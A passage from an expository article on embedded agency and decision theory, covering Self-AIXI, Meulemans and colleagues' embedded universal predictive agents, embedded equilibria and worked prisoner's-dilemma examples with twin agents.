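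The swimmer shows how such an underestimate can arise. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it always takes the act with the highest conditional value, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the hypothesis that it acts at random. Suppose it also expects that, if it does choose by value, it will stay on the island. Jumping would then be conclusive evidence that it acts at random, and a random agent drowns half the time, so

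V(jump) = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45

The agent stays, as it expected. It was right about the environment and nearly certain of the truth about itself, but it gets 0 when it could have had 10. Raising the 99.9% to any higher figure below 100% doesn't change this. If the agent instead expects that an agent choosing by value would jump, then jumping is hardly any evidence of randomness, so V(jump) is about 9.97 and the agent jumps. In both cases, the agent's expectation leads it to act as expected, as in the cosmic ray problem.

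The published analysis of Self-AIXI avoids cases like this by assuming, roughly, that the agent's estimates are not much worse after acts it wouldn't take than after acts it would. In the swimmer's case, this means assuming the swimmer knows it would swim, though it has never jumped. Wyeth objects that the assumption is obscure and comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Agents uncertain about which universe they are in

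Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the same approach for groups of learning agents. They use the word "universe" for a hypothesis that describes an agent's policy and its environment together, including any other agents. The agent updates its weights on these hypotheses using both acts and observations, and it predicts what will follow an act by conditioning on that act. The researchers chose conditioning over causal decision theory because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

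If every universe is deterministic, an agent that supposes it will take some act rules out all the universes in which it does something else. The agent picks the act that leaves the most weight on universes with high rewards, so it chooses as if its act decided which universe it lived in.

Whether this differs from ordinary planning depends on the agent's initial beliefs. Suppose the agent considers two policies, always cooperating and always defecting, equally likely to be its own, and is 95% sure that the other player has the same policy. The pair "both cooperate" then has a weight of 0.475, compared with 0.25 if the two policies were independent. Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection by the logarithm of the ratio between these weights, which they call the degree of functional similarity. Here it is about 0.93 bits. The weighted average over all four pairs is about 0.71 bits,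 compared with a maximum of 1 bit for perfect twins. If the measure is zero for every pairing of a policy with an environment, the agent's acts give it no evidence about the environment, and it behaves like a conventional agent.

Their results depend on the "grain of truth" condition, a term from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. The agent's mixture must give enough weight to the true universe, including the agent itself and everyone it interacts with, that every history gets at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. If it does, the agent's predictions converge on the correct probabilities, even if the other agents keep changing as they learn.

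The condition is hard to meet because the agents' policies depend on their hypotheses. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each chooses its best policy given that list. If the first player's policy isn't on the second player's list, the second can add it. But the second player's best policy may then change to one that isn't on the first player's list, and adding that policy could change the first player's best policy.

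Reflective oracles are one solution to this problem, as they are for AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues extend them to agents that model themselves as part of the universe. They also propose an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", which is a predictor for universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and prove that one exists.

### Two embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium to describe how such agents end up behaving, and both take into account the evidence from an agent's own acts.

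In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's model correctly predicts what happens, and each agent's policy is best according to its own model when the agent conditions on its own acts. The models may differ about what would follow an act that nobody takes.

In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents use the same beliefs to predict what would follow such an act. These beliefs represent how the agents' policies are related, for example through a common design.

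Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium. Suppose each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that each twin believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε. Conditional on defecting itself, each twin is certain that the other defects too, so it expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. These values stay the same as ε approaches 0. Both twins therefore cooperate, and nothing that happens contradicts their beliefs.

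Taylor used a similar limit to value the $10 bill correctly. Here the result depends on which mistakes the agent imagines. If the twins' mistakes are independent, then as ε approaches 0, a twin that defects expects the other to cooperate. Defecting is worth 3, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. With independent policies, the only equilibria are the Nash equilibria. The definition doesn't determine whether two agents are related in the right way, so the shared beliefs have to come from outside it.

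Meulemans and colleagues prove their main convergence results for repeated games in which every agent sees all the acts and knows its own payoffs. If every agent satisfies the grain-of-truth condition and gives every history a positive probability, the agents eventually get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share the same mixture, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria involve behaviour that no embedded equilibrium allows.

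### Twins who have to find out that they are twins

Another example shows how cooperation could arise from learning. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each starts with credence α that the other has the same policy, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from a large set.

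If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player is independent, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. An agent that conditions on its own act therefore cooperates when its credence that the other player is a copy exceeds one half.

At first the agents defect, but they always make the same choice, which is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy from the set would have defected in every round so far. After any number of rounds of mutual defection,

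P(copy) = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

The credence rises as m falls. Suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of the policies always defect, and half of the remaining defectors switch to cooperation each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | P(copy) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

They cooperate from the fourth round on. But if α is 0.05, the credence never rises above about 0.34, so they defect forever, even though they are exactly alike. In general, they come to cooperate only if α is greater than m∞/(1 + m∞), where m∞ is the probability that a policy from the set never stops defecting. This threshold is about 0.09 in the example.

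An opponent that only seems to be a copy can exploit such an agent only once. If the opponent defects when the agent cooperates, the two have made different choices in the same situation, so they can't have the same policy. The agent's credence that the opponent is a copy then falls to zero, and the agent defects from then on.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high α, because the description of a universe with two copies of one program is about half as long as that of a universe with two different programs of similar complexity. For example, a 100-bit program and a copy of it need little more than 100 bits, while that program and another particular 100-bit program need about 200. But the argument seems weaker than this comparison suggests, because there may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ other programs of that length, and together they can have as much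 weight as the copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's weights always create some connection between an agent's policy and its environment, but not that the connection is strong enough for cooperation.

A conventional agent can also learn to cooperate here if its hypotheses include an environment in which the other player's act copies its own. If the agent gives this hypothesis a prior weight of α, it cooperates under the same condition as before, but it then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that conventional agents and agents that model themselves have the same subjective equilibria when they have to learn their rewards from observation. The advantage of conditioning is that an agent can cooperate because it correctly believes that the other player is a copy, without a false belief about what its act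 causes.

### Where the theorems stop

The convergence results guarantee that an agent's predictions become accurate for the acts it takes, but they don't guarantee this for other acts. When agents have to learn their rewards, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, even a combination in which an agent always takes the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need to explore, but leave open how to adapt existing exploration methods to agents whose acts are evidence about their environment.

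The agents in these theorems also need a way to plan their later acts. The basic agent of Meulemans and colleagues chooses a whole policy and ignores its predictions of its own acts when planning. It would jump into the water and swim, but it would also go into the radioactive room. Meulemans and colleagues also define versions that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on self-prediction. As such an agent learns, its self-predictions come to reflect its planning. If they already reflect one step of planning, then planning one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. To prove that this process leads to nearly optimal behaviour, the researchers need the same kind of assumption as the analysis of Self-AIXI, and they show that this assumption fails for mixtures with Solomonoff's weights. The agent can do without the assumption if it plans further ahead as time goes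 on, but then it relies less and less on its self-predictions.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a useful model of AI systems built on foundation models, large models trained to predict data such as text. When a foundation model continues a record of an AI system's work, it predicts both the system's actions and its observations. Systems built on the same foundation model are also likely to behave alike, so one system's act could be evidence about another's.

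The theorems do not establish this analogy. They apply to agents that update their beliefs perfectly and give enough weight to the true universe, and nobody has shown that a trained network does either. They also assume that the agent chooses the act with the highest conditional value. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers usually use the predictive model as a starting point for the system's policy, then reinforce whatever earned high rewards in the past. A system trained this way may be able to predict its own acts without using those predictions to choose between them.
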